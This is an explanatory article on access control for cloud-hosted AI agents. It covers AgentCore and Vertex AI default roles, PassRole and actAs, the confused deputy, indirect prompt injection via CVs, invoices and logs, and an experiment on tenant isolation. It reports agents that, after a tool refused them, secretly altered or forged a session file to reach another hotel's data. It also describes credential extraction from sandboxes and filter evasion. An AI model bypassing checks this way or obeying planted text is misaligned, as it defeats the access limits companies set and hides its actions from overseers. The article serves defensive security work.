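Unit 42 and Zenity dealt with Amazon over the same months. The dates below come from Unit 42's account and from Zenity's timeline as Cornelißen gives it.

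| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports its findings on the default role |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can hand over its credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the breadth of the default role |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 clarifications on its findings |
| 14 February 2026 | AWS makes new agents use version 2 of the metadata service |
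| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the underlying cause |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks the default role and finds its permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes |

The February change made the first step harder. Under version 2, a caller must first obtain a session token with a different type of request, according to Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime*. That blocks a tool that can only fetch web pages, but not an agent that can run its own code. Trend Micro sells automated security checks, including one that looks for AgentCore agents without this requirement.

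The change to the role itself probably matters more. By 29 September, the default role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from Amazon's secret store, and AWS had also narrowed other permissions. Zenity knows only that the change came after 22 June, more than five months after its report on the role.

Narrowing the default role's permissions does not necessarily help customers who already have agents. The toolkit creates each role in the customer's own account, and a new template does not by itself change existing roles, so these customers may still need to check theirs.

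The policy that AWS's guide now gives for the role omits the permissions on memories, code interpreters and other agents. It still allows the role to download every image in the account's region and to list log names, the two permissions that revealed memory identifiers. An attacker can do little with an identifier without access to the memories, but an agent with this policy can still read the source code in other teams' images. The guide also recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects.

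Amazon does not accept that AgentCorruption was a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson told *CSO Online* and *The Next Web* that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". Amazon has a case if a vulnerability is a way to do something that the system's rules forbid. The metadata service exists to give an agent's software the credentials of its role, the role allowed what its policy listed, and no check failed.

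Zenity describes the same events as an isolation failure because it applies a different standard, based on what a customer would reasonably expect. A customer who learns that every agent runs in its own virtual machine may well conclude that taking over one agent does not give access to the others, but with the default role it did.

### Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine

In March 2026, a few weeks before its AgentCore study, Unit 42 published a similar study called *Double Agents*. It covers Agent Engine, the part of Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform that runs customers' agents.

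The researchers wrote and deployed an agent with a tool that returned the credentials of the identity the agent ran under, so they did not have to manipulate a well-behaved agent, as Zenity did. The closest real case is a company that installs someone else's agent without inspecting its code. Unit 42 warns that attackers can disguise malicious software as a helpful agent and share it with developers.

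The credentials belonged to a service agent, which by default could list and read every file in every storage bucket in the customer's project. (A bucket is a container for files, and a project is roughly Google's equivalent of an AWS account.) An AI agent deployed to answer questions about office opening hours could therefore read payroll files stored in the same project.

The same credentials also gave access to some of Google's own resources. The researchers downloaded private container images that contain the core of Agent Engine. Google denied them access to the private repositories when they tried as ordinary customers, so the access came from the service agent's identity. They also read deployment files in a separate Google-managed project that hosts the agent. One of those files contained a reference to another restricted bucket, which they could not access with the credentials.

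Unit 42's researchers could read the images, but Google told them that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the images it uses in production. Those controls protect other customers, because an attacker who could alter a shared image might reach everyone who used it.

Unit 42 also raised a concern about OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services a program can use with a given credential. The default scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. The scopes gave no access on their own, because the service agent would also have needed an access permission to read anyone's mail, and Google does not grant that permission by default. Narrower scopes would have provided a second safeguard, but their absence is a smaller problem than the access to storage.

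Google responded by rewriting its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It recommended that customers replace the service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the AI agent needs. Google also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's example may no longer work. Unit 42 does not mention any reduction in the service agent's default permissions.

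### Who is responsible for a default role

Cloud providers usually divide security between themselves and their customers. The provider protects the data centres and the software that runs the cloud, and the customer decides who may do what in its own account. Under this division, an agent's role is the customer's responsibility.

The argument is strongest for AgentCore. The toolkit creates the role in the customer's account, where the customer can read it, edit it or choose another, and only the customer knows what the agent is for. AWS calls the product a starter toolkit and states that its roles are unsuitable for production, so a company that exposes a test configuration to the public has made its own mistake.

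It is weaker in the Google case. Google creates the service agent and sets its default permissions. The customer can replace the agent, but first has to learn that it exists and that it can read all the storage in the project. Google rewrote its documentation after Unit 42's report, so it evidently thought the documentation could be clearer.

AWS added its AgentCore warning only after Unit 42 had reported the problem, so earlier users of the toolkit did not have it. Within a customer's organization, a developer who accepts a default role may also expose the memories of another team that never used the toolkit's defaults, and both may be unaware of this.

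The default may also have been broader than necessary. AWS later removed the permissions to invoke other agents, read private conversations and retrieve secrets, but kept offering automatic role creation, which suggests that many agents can start without those permissions. Developers who need one of them presumably have to add it now, which takes some time. A provider might argue that overly narrow defaults lead frustrated developers to attach an administrator's policy instead. This surely happens, but those developers at least make a choice that a colleague can question.

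It seems fair to hold customers responsible for the role an agent has in production, and providers for how broad the default role is, since only the provider can change the default for everybody. Whether AgentCorruption was technically a vulnerability matters less here, although the label can affect whether customers learn of the problem. Providers often notify customers about vulnerabilities, but customers have to find warnings in the documentation themselves.

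Amazon may be moving towards giving each agent its own identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported on 2 December that AWS had previewed such identities at re:Invent, its annual conference. Separate identities would make each agent's actions easier to trace but would not necessarily narrow its access. The toolkit already created a separate role for each agent, and it gave those roles access to one another's resources.

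### How common default roles are in production

Nobody appears to have published an independent count of production agents that run under default roles. The AgentCore and Vertex AI researchers worked with agents they had deployed themselves, so their results show what the defaults allowed but not how many companies relied on them. Mitigant says the exposure in production is real for organisations that missed Amazon's warning, but does not establish how many did.

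The closest figures come from another vendor, Pluto Security. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports the company's data, in which most risky behaviour by agents came from access they already had. This is consistent with broad roles being common, but the data describe what agents did and do not separate default roles from roles that somebody deliberately made broad.

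AWS could make a reasonable estimate of how many agents serving real users have the default policy. The roles that the toolkit creates share a fixed prefix, so AWS could count the active agents whose roles have it, and customers can do the same in their own accounts. The count would include test agents and agents whose roles developers have since narrowed, and it would miss roles with other names into which developers had copied the default policy. To correct it, someone would have to read the policies and find out which agents serve real users.

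## Rights to run or edit a component that has its own role

A narrow role limits what an agent can do, but not who else can use that role. Zenity's researchers obtained an agent's credentials by asking the agent for them in a chat. Some employees don't need to ask, because they are allowed to run code in the agent's environment or edit the agent. **Anyone who can choose what a component executes can use that component's role**, whether the component is a server, a hosted function, a code interpreter or an agent.

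Google Cloud gives the example of an engineer who can log in to a server but has no permission to act as the service account attached to it. Any program she runs on the server can access everything the service account can, so in practice she has the account's permissions. An AI agent, by contrast, might refuse some of her requests.

### PassRole and actAs

Cloud providers dealt with one part of this problem long before they sold AI agents. A customer who starts a server on AWS can attach a role to it. Without a further check, any employee who could start servers could attach an administrator's role to a new server, log in to it and use the role.

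AWS's *Granting Permission to Launch EC2 Instances with IAM Roles (PassRole Permission)* explains how the PassRole permission prevents users from gaining extra access through a server's role. In its example, Alice may use only servers and storage. If she could attach a role with more permissions to a server, she could log in to that server, obtain the role's credentials and send requests that her employer never meant to allow. PassRole specifies which roles she may attach. AWS advises companies to let people attach only roles that match their own permissions.

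PassRole is a permission, not an action that anyone can perform. When someone creates a component and names a role for it, the service checks whether that person holds PassRole for that role. AWS points out that the activity log therefore has no PassRole entries. To see which role a component received, an investigator has to find the entry for the component's creation.

Google's equivalent is called actAs. A user needs this permission on a service account before attaching the account to a server or another resource, but Google Cloud lists several services that used to skip the check. Users without actAs on App Engine's default service account could still deploy web applications that ran under it. That account automatically received the Editor role, which can read and modify everything in the project, so permission to deploy one small application could amount to control over the whole project.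 Cloud Composer, a service for scheduling work, let users without actAs attach any service account in the project.

According to the blog post *GCP .actAs d-day* (kattraxler, 2021), Google set 27 January 2021 as the date for requiring actAs more widely. The old behaviour continues in some organisations whose users would otherwise have lost the ability to deploy. Kattraxler also warned against the quick fix of granting Google's ready-made role containing actAs for a whole project, because the user can then attach every service account in that project.

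### Using a component that already has a role

Both checks take place when somebody attaches a role, which for most AWS services happens once, during setup. A person who uses the component later does not name a role, so no PassRole check is needed.

People usually want a component to use its own role's permissions rather than its caller's. When a shopper opens a product page, a hosted function reads the product database. She shouldn't need permission on the database herself, because she supplies only the name of a product and the developer's code determines what the function does with it.

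Giving a component its own role stops being safe when the caller supplies the code. Some components are built to run any code their callers send, and an employee who can edit a component can replace its code. In either case, the caller's code runs with a role that someone else attached.

Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) describes a catalogue of ways to gain permissions on AWS, from a company that sells cloud security. The catalogue distinguishes creating a component, which requires PassRole, from modifying an existing one, which does not. Modification depends on more circumstances, though. For example, permission to change the code of hosted functions gives an attacker nothing new unless

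- a function exists and has a role,
- the role has permissions the attacker lacks, and
- something runs the function after the change.

An attacker who can't run the function has to wait for someone else to do so.

Automated scanners miss many of these routes. Spencer Gietzen, a security researcher, published 21 of them in 2018. Datadog had catalogued 65 by December 2025, including 27 that none of the open-source scanners it evaluated detected. One of those scanners, PMapper, missed the route of creating an AgentCore code interpreter with a powerful role and then running code in it.

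Providers can also check permissions at the time of use. Google's OS Login, an optional way to manage logins to Linux servers, requires a user to have both permission to log in and actAs on the server's service account. With OS Login, the engineer in Google's example could not log in. But other login methods check actAs only when a user registers a key or requests a password, and later logins don't require it.

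### AgentCore interpreters and runtimes

The standard code interpreter on Amazon's AgentCore has no role, so running code in it gives no access to the customer's cloud. Customers can also create custom interpreters with execution roles, for instance so that an agent's programs can read stored files. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, from a company that sells controls on cloud permissions, showed that people could use these interpreters without going through an agent. Anyone allowed to start a session and invoke an interpreter could send it code, which then ran with the interpreter's role. (The default role that Unit 42 studied gave agents the same opportunity.)

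Custom interpreters have a Sandbox setting that cuts them off from the internet. Sonrai Security found that code in a sandboxed interpreter could reach storage but not most other AWS services. Its follow-up, *Sandboxed to Compromised*, describes obtaining the role's temporary credentials from inside the sandbox and using them outside it, where the role's other permissions also worked. A filter on the submitted code was supposed to block access to the credentials but was easy to evade.

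Sonrai reported the evasion to AWS. AWS replied that access to the credentials was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for configuring roles properly and avoiding excessive privileges. It also published a page of advice on the subject.

BeyondTrust, which sells tools for managing privileged access, extended this work in 2026. Its *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* covers custom interpreters, the runtimes that host agents, managed runtimes called harnesses, and the browsers that agents operate. If one of these components has a role, someone who can run code in it, or control it in the case of a browser, can obtain the role's credentials. For runtimes and harnesses, a single permission is enough to run commands alongside the agent with full control of its virtual machine. These commands bypass the model, so neither its instructions nor any filter on its conversations can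 stop them.

AWS deliberately added shell command execution to AgentCore Runtime in March 2026. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports shell command execution* (2026) presents it as a way for developers to run tests and install software without writing their own code for the purpose. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that not everyone who can invoke an agent should also be able to run commands. But a policy that allows all AgentCore actions also allows running commands, so people who already had such a policy gained this ability when the feature launched, even though nobody had changed the policy.

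BeyondTrust also found that runtimes that accept only login tokens, not requests signed with AWS credentials, reject these commands, so this route is unavailable for some agents.

An attacker who has PassRole and the necessary creation permissions can create a component with the most powerful role they are allowed to pass. One who can only use existing components is limited to the roles those components already have.

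By default, AWS's activity log records the creation of these components but not their use. A customer can turn on additional logging, which shows who ran a command and on which component, but not the command itself. Runtimes and harnesses automatically write the commands to a separate log. Interpreters record submitted code only if the customer sets this up, and browsers provide no record of what happened during a session.

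### A limit on the role or on its callers

AWS's page of advice, AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, tells customers to give a component's role "equal or fewer privileges than the users who can invoke it". If R is the set of the role's permissions and P(u) the set of a user's own permissions, this means

R ⊆ P(u) for every user u who can invoke the component.

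Invoking a component that meets this condition does not give anyone a permission they lacked. The code runner in Ana and Ben's company does not meet it, because the runner's role can read secrets and the agent that invokes the runner cannot. Following AWS's advice would have revealed that problem.

However, the shared agent also fails this rule. Its role would have to fit within both Ana's permissions and Ben's, and they have none in common, so the role would be empty. The rule would also forbid the shop's product page. The rule makes most sense for people who can choose the component's code, because they can use every permission its role has. If people can only chat with the component or submit data, a company may reasonably give it more access than they have, depending on how far the company trusts it to refuse improper requests.

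AWS offers this as advice and leaves the comparison to customers. Another approach is to restrict who can invoke the component. Sonrai complained that customers could not attach a policy to an interpreter to specify who could call it. An organisation-wide rule could block all other callers, but the developer who creates an interpreter usually can't write such a rule. In December 2025, Kamino reported in *I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime after it added support* that AWS had introduced policies that specify permitted callers for runtimes and gateways. In January 2026, AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* still did not list interpreters.

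### Vertex AI service agents

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found two similar routes on Google's Vertex AI. They work for XM Cyber, which sells software for finding such routes. Their article appeared two months before Unit 42's similarly named study.

For the first route, Shparaga and Hasson started with permission to update an existing agent on Agent Engine. They put their own code into one of the agent's tools. When someone next used the tool, the code ran under Google's service agent, which gave them access to the project's chat sessions, the agents' memories and the files in storage. They needed no storage permission to deliver the code, because Google accepted it from a public storage bucket in another account.

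The other route started from a role meant only for reading. Ray on Vertex AI runs large computing jobs on groups of servers called clusters, and the Vertex AI Viewer role lets holders list clusters and see their details. Google's web console also showed them a link to a command line on the cluster's main server, with full control of that server. From there, viewers could obtain the credentials of another service agent and use them to read and write data in storage, logs and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

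That service agent's role also included permission to obtain credentials for other service accounts. The OAuth scopes on its credentials blocked this.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

### Dialogflow CX

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer-service chatbots. Developers can add Python code, called Code Blocks, to an agent. Google Cloud's *Access control* explains that they can also limit a person's access to a single agent within a project. For example, a company could let a contractor edit only the agent that answers questions about opening hours, while another agent in the project handles payments.

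Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) showed that the contractor could have taken over the payment agent too, if both agents used Code Blocks. Google ran the Code Blocks of all agents in a project in one shared environment, where code from one agent could alter the program that ran every agent's code. An attacker could then read users' conversations and message users in an agent's name, for example to ask them to re-enter a password. Restoring the original Code Block made the agent's settings look normal, but the altered program kept running in an environment that Google's customer couldn't inspect.

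Very little of this authority came from a role. Varonis obtained credentials for the environment's service account, but that account had few permissions. The attacker gained access to the other agents because their code ran in the same environment. A list of roles and permissions would not have shown this access, and customers could not see the shared environment.

The Hacker News (2026) noted that an attacker needed edit permission on an agent with Code Blocks, so the likely attackers were malicious insiders or people who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis, which sells data security, reported the problem in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June, and Varonis knows of no attacks before then.

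In March 2026 Google patched a separate flaw in how playbooks, the workflows that contain Code Blocks, are imported. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), a missing authorization check let a user with certain roles import a malicious playbook and potentially take over the whole project.

### Microsoft's agent administrator role

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory of an organisation's identities, including those of its software. Microsoft calls these software identities service principals. It added identities for AI agents and a role called Agent ID Administrator to manage them. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* found that someone with this role could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add a login credential and sign in as the service principal. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over a service principal that had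 the Global Administrator role.

The user gained all of an identity's permissions by changing who controlled it rather than the code that ran under it. Silverfort suspects this was possible because of how Microsoft had built agent identities. They are a special type of service principal, and the check on ownership changes apparently did not distinguish them from other service principals.

Silverfort, an identity security vendor, reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed it, paid a bounty and finished rolling out a fix by 9 April. Few of Silverfort's customers were using the role yet, although about 99% had at least one highly privileged service principal that an attacker could have targeted. Entra's administration screen did not mark the role as privileged, so administrators may have assigned it with little thought. Microsoft agreed to correct that too.

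### Flaws and intended behaviour

Google treated the Dialogflow finding as a flaw, and Microsoft did the same with the Entra finding, while AWS defended the behaviour of AgentCore and Google defended that of Vertex AI. One reasonable way to separate these cases is by whether the provider had set a limit that its system failed to enforce.

| Case | Limit | Enforced? | Provider's position |
|---|---|---|---|
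| AgentCore | Only permitted callers can run code | Yes | Intended |
| Agent Engine | Only permitted users can update an agent | Yes | Intended |
| Ray on Vertex AI | Viewers can only read | No | Intended |
| Dialogflow CX | An editor can be limited to one agent | No | Flaw, fixed |
| Entra | The role manages only agent identities | No | Flaw, fixed |

Google's answer in the Ray case is hard to defend by the standard it seems to have applied to Dialogflow, because a viewer who can write to a database can do far more than an administrator would expect the role to allow.

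AgentCore's place in the table is also debatable. AWS published its page on credentials only after Sonrai's report. According to Sonrai, AWS had promised in its documentation "complete isolation with no external network access" for sandboxed interpreters. Strictly, this means only that the interpreter can't reach the internet, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that the role's credentials couldn't leave the sandbox either.

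Google has also treated these rights differently at different times. It once let users deploy applications without actAs but later required it. It also fixed an earlier Vertex AI problem that Unit 42 had found. SC Media reported that custom training jobs ran with a service agent's permissions, so a user who could start a job could misuse those permissions. That problem closely resembles the Agent Engine route that Google calls intended.

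The providers have a good argument about command execution, provided the administrator knows that a permission allows someone to run code. Some people have to run code on a company's systems, and anyone who can log in to a server with a role has always been able to use that role. Few people would call that a flaw in the server. AWS's command feature clearly allows someone to run code, but it is not at all clear that a role called Viewer does.

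Behaviour that the provider calls intended may need more attention from customers than a flaw. They have to control that behaviour for as long as they use the product, whereas once a provider has fixed a flaw, they only have to check whether anyone used it beforehand. A security team that worked only on confirmed flaws would leave the AgentCore and Vertex AI routes open.

### Who can invoke, who can edit and which role runs

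To find these routes, a reviewer has to start from the components rather than people's policies. For each component that runs code, the reviewer needs to know which role it runs under, who can invoke it and who can edit it.

Suppose Ana and Ben's company also employs Carla, who tests the code runner, and Dev, who maintains the agent's tools. Neither Carla nor Dev has any of the five permissions in the earlier example.

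| Component | Role's permissions | Who can invoke it | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read billing, approve spending, restart services, request spending | Ana and Ben, by chat | Dev |
| Code runner | Read secrets | The agent; Carla, with her own code | The platform team |

Carla can read the secrets because the runner executes whatever she sends it. Dev can use the agent's four permissions by changing its tools, and he can get the fifth by having the agent call the runner. He can therefore both request and approve spending on his own. A review of the people who chat with the agent would not include Carla or Dev.

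Besides people who can edit the agent's code, the "edit" column has to include anyone who can change files in a storage location the component loads code from, add login credentials to the component's identity, or change its settings. Google warns that such a storage location must be at least as secure as the attached service account. On AgentCore, anyone who can create or update a runtime can configure it to run agents with elevated privileges, and AWS advises granting those permissions only to people trusted with that decision.

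For the "invoke" column, the reviewer has to work out which actions each wildcard covers and note whether the caller can supply code or only data. The reviewer also has to check read-only roles, because of cases like Ray, and update the list when a provider adds a feature, since an old wildcard may already allow people to use it.

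## The agent as a confused deputy

Carla and Dev gain authority because they can choose what the code runner or the agent executes. Most people who deal with an agent can only ask it for something or write text that it later reads. Whether they also gain authority depends on which of its permissions the agent uses in response. A program led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy. The term comes from an accident with a billing file in the 1970s.

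### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging information. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's directory, where the statistics file was stored.

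Tymshare kept its billing file in the same directory as its compiler. One customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write debugging information there. The customer could not write to the billing file, but the compiler could, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources. The customer let it write to the customer's files, and Tymshare let it write to the compiler's own directory. Its programmers meant it to use the customer's authority for debugging information and Tymshare's for statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority a request relied on. The operating system allowed any request that either authority permitted.

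Hardy rejects some obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging information in its own directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and a programmer would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare granted the compiler the extra permission. An administrator who widens an agent's role can cause the same problem without touching the agent's code.

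Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state which authority it was using. A request to open the billing file under the customer's authority would then correctly fail. However, some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and they needed authority over things other than files.

Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable references that Miller later analysed. The customer gives the compiler a reference that identifies the output file and permits writing to it, and Tymshare gives the compiler a separate reference for the statistics file. A customer who has no reference to the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there, even if they know the file's name.

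### The cloud version and its usual remedy

Cloud customers face the same problem when they hire another company to manage their accounts. In an example from AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a customer hires Example Corp to monitor its spending and creates a role that Example Corp may assume. Example Corp has many customers, and each tells it which role to use. Role names are not secret, so a second customer can give Example Corp the name of the first customer's role. Example Corp then accesses the first customer's account on behalf of the second customer.

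The usual remedy is a condition in the role's trust policy. Example Corp assigns each customer a unique value, called an external ID, and sends it whenever it assumes a role for that customer. The first customer's role accepts only that customer's value. If the stranger supplies that role's name, Example Corp sends the stranger's value and AWS refuses the request. This works only because Example Corp controls the values, since a customer who could choose a value could use another customer's.

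Amazon's own services can also become confused deputies. CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, can write its logs to a storage bucket in another account. If the bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write without conditions, anyone who knows the bucket's name can configure CloudTrail to send logs there, because the policy doesn't restrict who configured the service. AWS services therefore identify the account and resource they are acting for, and a bucket's owner can add conditions to the policy so that it accepts only the expected ones. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* recommends the same conditions for roles used by Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

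Customers have to add these conditions themselves, and many don't. Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *Serverless, Low-Code & CI/CD Pipelines*, a chapter of an online guide to cloud attacks, describes a flaw in AppSync, an Amazon service that can query other services using a role the customer selects. AppSync checked that the role belonged to the customer's own account, but researchers at Datadog found a way around the check. Someone with permission to configure AppSync in one account could then have it use a role in a stranger's account to reach that stranger's database. The trust policy written by AppSync's setup wizard had no condition that would have stopped this. The victim's activity log would have shown only AppSync's actions.

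These conditions distinguish customers, accounts and resources, but Ana and Ben use the same agent in the same account. A condition on the agent's role can keep other companies out, but it can't stop Ben from approving his own spending because it has the same value for Ana and Ben.

### A definition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy for agents. If P(x) again stands for the permissions of a principal x, and d is permission to access some resource, the definition amounts to this:

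d ∉ P(user), d ∈ P(agent), and the agent uses d to carry out the user's request.

Their example is a user who asks for all employees' salaries. The user isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it runs the query. The case of the engineer who asked why checkout was slow also fits the definition, where d is permission to read the database logs, even though she never asked for the logs and did nothing wrong.

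*Proof-of-Continuity* gives a similar definition and applies it to Hardy's compiler. It makes causation a separate condition, so the deputy must use the permission because of the request. An agent that reads the personnel database for a scheduled job while the user is chatting with it would not count as a confused deputy.

Read literally, both definitions also cover the function behind a shop's product page, although its developer intended shoppers to see the products. Siu and colleagues add in their explanation that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions and failed to recognise this. Whether an agent should do so depends on what the company wants users to obtain through it, which cannot be determined from the formula.

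### A user who asks for too much and an outsider who plants text

In the salary example, the user asks for something they aren't allowed to have. The model might not refuse because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction. The request may also come from another agent, which lacks a permission and asks an agent that has it.

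An outsider can use indirect prompt injection to influence an agent without sending it a request. They write instructions into a web page, an email or a support ticket, and the agent follows them when it reads the text for another purpose. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve them for interview. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

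(People also speak of direct prompt injection, in which the user tells the model to disregard the instructions of the company that deployed it. This is one way for a user to ask for too much.)

Operations agents read a lot of text that outsiders can influence. A log may record whatever a visitor typed into a login form, and anyone may be able to open a ticket. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two diagrams, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of text came from. A log store belongs in both diagrams because the agent needs permission to read it and may find an outsider's instructions inside.

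Each such source adds an arrow to the worst-case calculation. If Ana and Ben's agent reads failed login attempts, an anonymous visitor with no permissions can steer it. The visitor's worst-case authority then becomes b, a, r, q and s, the same as Ana's.

Some instructions from outside are legitimate. Siu and colleagues point out that a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey the line about the oven temperature. They count text as indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's task. This is much harder to check than the salary case, where a program can look up two permissions. The program would have to know which text caused the model's call and whether the call serves the task, and Siu and colleagues say that real systems can only approximate both.

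Their definition also has a gap that matters for repairs, because their combined formula accepts any outside instruction that serves the task. In one of their examples, a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They call this a security violation, but the formula accepts it because paying serves the shopping task. A planted "repair" could pass in the same way, because the agent's task is to make repairs.

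Checking the user's permissions stops users from exceeding them through the agent, but it may not stop an instruction planted by an outsider. If the agent could use only Ben's permissions when working for Ben, it could not approve his spending. But suppose a supplier's invoice contains a planted instruction to approve spending, and Ana asks the agent to summarise the invoice. Ana is allowed to approve spending, so the check passes. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data after reading web pages, describes the uncertainty in such cases as being about what the user intended, whereas in older cases it was about whom the deputy was serving. The supplier also doesn't need to know the format of the agent's tools, because the model translates a plain-language instruction into the right call.

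### The stochastic deputy

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that the remedies for Hardy's compiler do not carry over to language models. They call a deputy stochastic, meaning partly random, if it meets three conditions:

- It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
- Nothing guarantees that its selection is correct, and identical inputs may lead to different selections.
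- Instructions and data reach it through one channel, so anyone who can place text there can compete with the user's instructions.

Hardy's compiler met only the first condition. If it had been given one capability for statistics and another for debugging information, its code would always have used the right one, but input text may lead a model with two capabilities to use the wrong one. Testing can't rule this out, because passing a thousand tests shows only that a model fails rarely. Baig and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker fully controls the model and ask what the rest of the system would still prevent.

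The paper's example is a hotel-management system run by Fandaqah, a company that employs three of the authors. Each hotel is a tenant, a customer whose data a shared service must keep separate from other customers' data. Conventional software names a hotel in each request, and the server checks that the user is allowed to access that hotel. This works well when a programmer's code chooses the hotel, but when a model writes the request, text from an outsider can change which hotel it names.

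Let E(u) be the set of hotels that user u is entitled to see. Then an attacker who controls the model can reach

Reachable(u) = the records of every hotel in E(u).

Suppose a regional manager looks after twenty hotels and asks the agent about tonight's arrivals at one of them. A guest has hidden instructions in a booking note. The model may now request data from any of the twenty hotels, and the server will approve each request because the manager is entitled to access them all. One successful injection can therefore expose everything the manager is allowed to see, even though the manager asked about only one hotel.

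The agent in this example has no permissions that the manager lacks, so it is not a confused deputy by Siu and colleagues' definition. The same reasoning applies to an operations agent with roles in many cloud accounts. If its tool takes an account number and checks only that the agent is allowed to access that account, text planted in one account's logs can make the agent access all the others.

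### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested whether the tool's design matters. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers, connecting some agents through MCP and others through a command line. The test user was entitled to three hotels and was working in one. Only the tool server had the database credentials.

The researchers compared three versions of the tool. The first took the hotel as an argument and checked it against the user's entitlement. The second had no hotel argument; the server took the hotel from the user's session. The third was the same as the first, but the model also had a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. The researchers judged every trial from the server's log instead of the agent's description of what it did.

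In some trials the user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as preparing a comparison:

| Version of the tool | Trials | Attempts seen | Served by the tool | Obtained another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked | 41 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Hotel argument and an instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the checked argument, the server fulfilled all 26 requests for another hotel's data. In the other 15 trials, the models declined to request the data. Several agents raised a concern about authorization but then supplied the figures.

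The standing instruction worked in all 33 trials. Anthropic's Claude, which supplied the data in all 18 of its trials without the instruction, never did so in 18 trials with it. But zero failures in 33 trials is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Removing the argument from the tool gives a different kind of assurance, because the model then has no way to specify another hotel.

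Other trials used injected text, either written to look like an order from the system or hidden in a guest's note. With the checked argument, agents disclosed another hotel's data in 46 of 132 such trials, and results varied widely between models. The same texts produced no disclosures in 108 trials with the other two versions.

The 12 disclosures without a hotel argument came from agents that bypassed the tool. The session's hotel was recorded in an ordinary file that these agents could write to from a command line. After the tool refused them, seven agents altered the file and five created a replacement. No attacker told them to do this, and none of them mentioned it to the user. The file couldn't limit access the way an external ID does, because the agents asking for access could change the value it held.

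Fandaqah's real system puts the user's entitlement in a signed token, which an agent can't forge without the signing key. The researchers sent that system altered and unsigned tokens, and it rejected them all. They conclude that a company needs both a tool that cannot specify another tenant and a credential that the agent cannot rewrite.

The forgeries were harder to detect than expected. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar session files, so it found the five replacements but missed the seven alterations. Some agents also used a session file from another trial, and the log attributed their requests to that trial's agent. Any log that identifies callers by their credentials can misattribute requests when one caller uses another's credentials.

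Removing the argument also requires the database to apply the limit to every table it reads, or it won't help. Fandaqah's hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel may point to a guest record that another hotel created. For one such link, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's record. A query restricted to one hotel's bookings could therefore still return names and phone numbers from another hotel's records.

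The experiment's definition of a disclosure is open to question. The user was allowed to access all three hotels, and comparing them is a normal request for a manager. In the 26 cases, agents went beyond the hotel they were told to work on, but the user received nothing that her permissions ruled out. Her employer might even have wanted the agent to help.

The paper's formal guarantee has a related limit, because it ensures only that the agent will stay within E(u), which the conventional check also achieves when it works. The agent is confined to one hotel only if the session's credential covers only one hotel, as it did in the experiment. For the regional manager, somebody would have to issue a narrower credential for each task.

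### Two demonstrations on operations agents

*Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes how the security company Straiker tested a repair agent with planted text. The researchers set up an online coffee shop with an agent, running on Amazon Bedrock, that watched for faults and fixed them without asking anyone. An anonymous visitor's failed login left a record in the shop's logs that was written to look like a monitoring alert with a recommended repair, and the agent carried out the repair.

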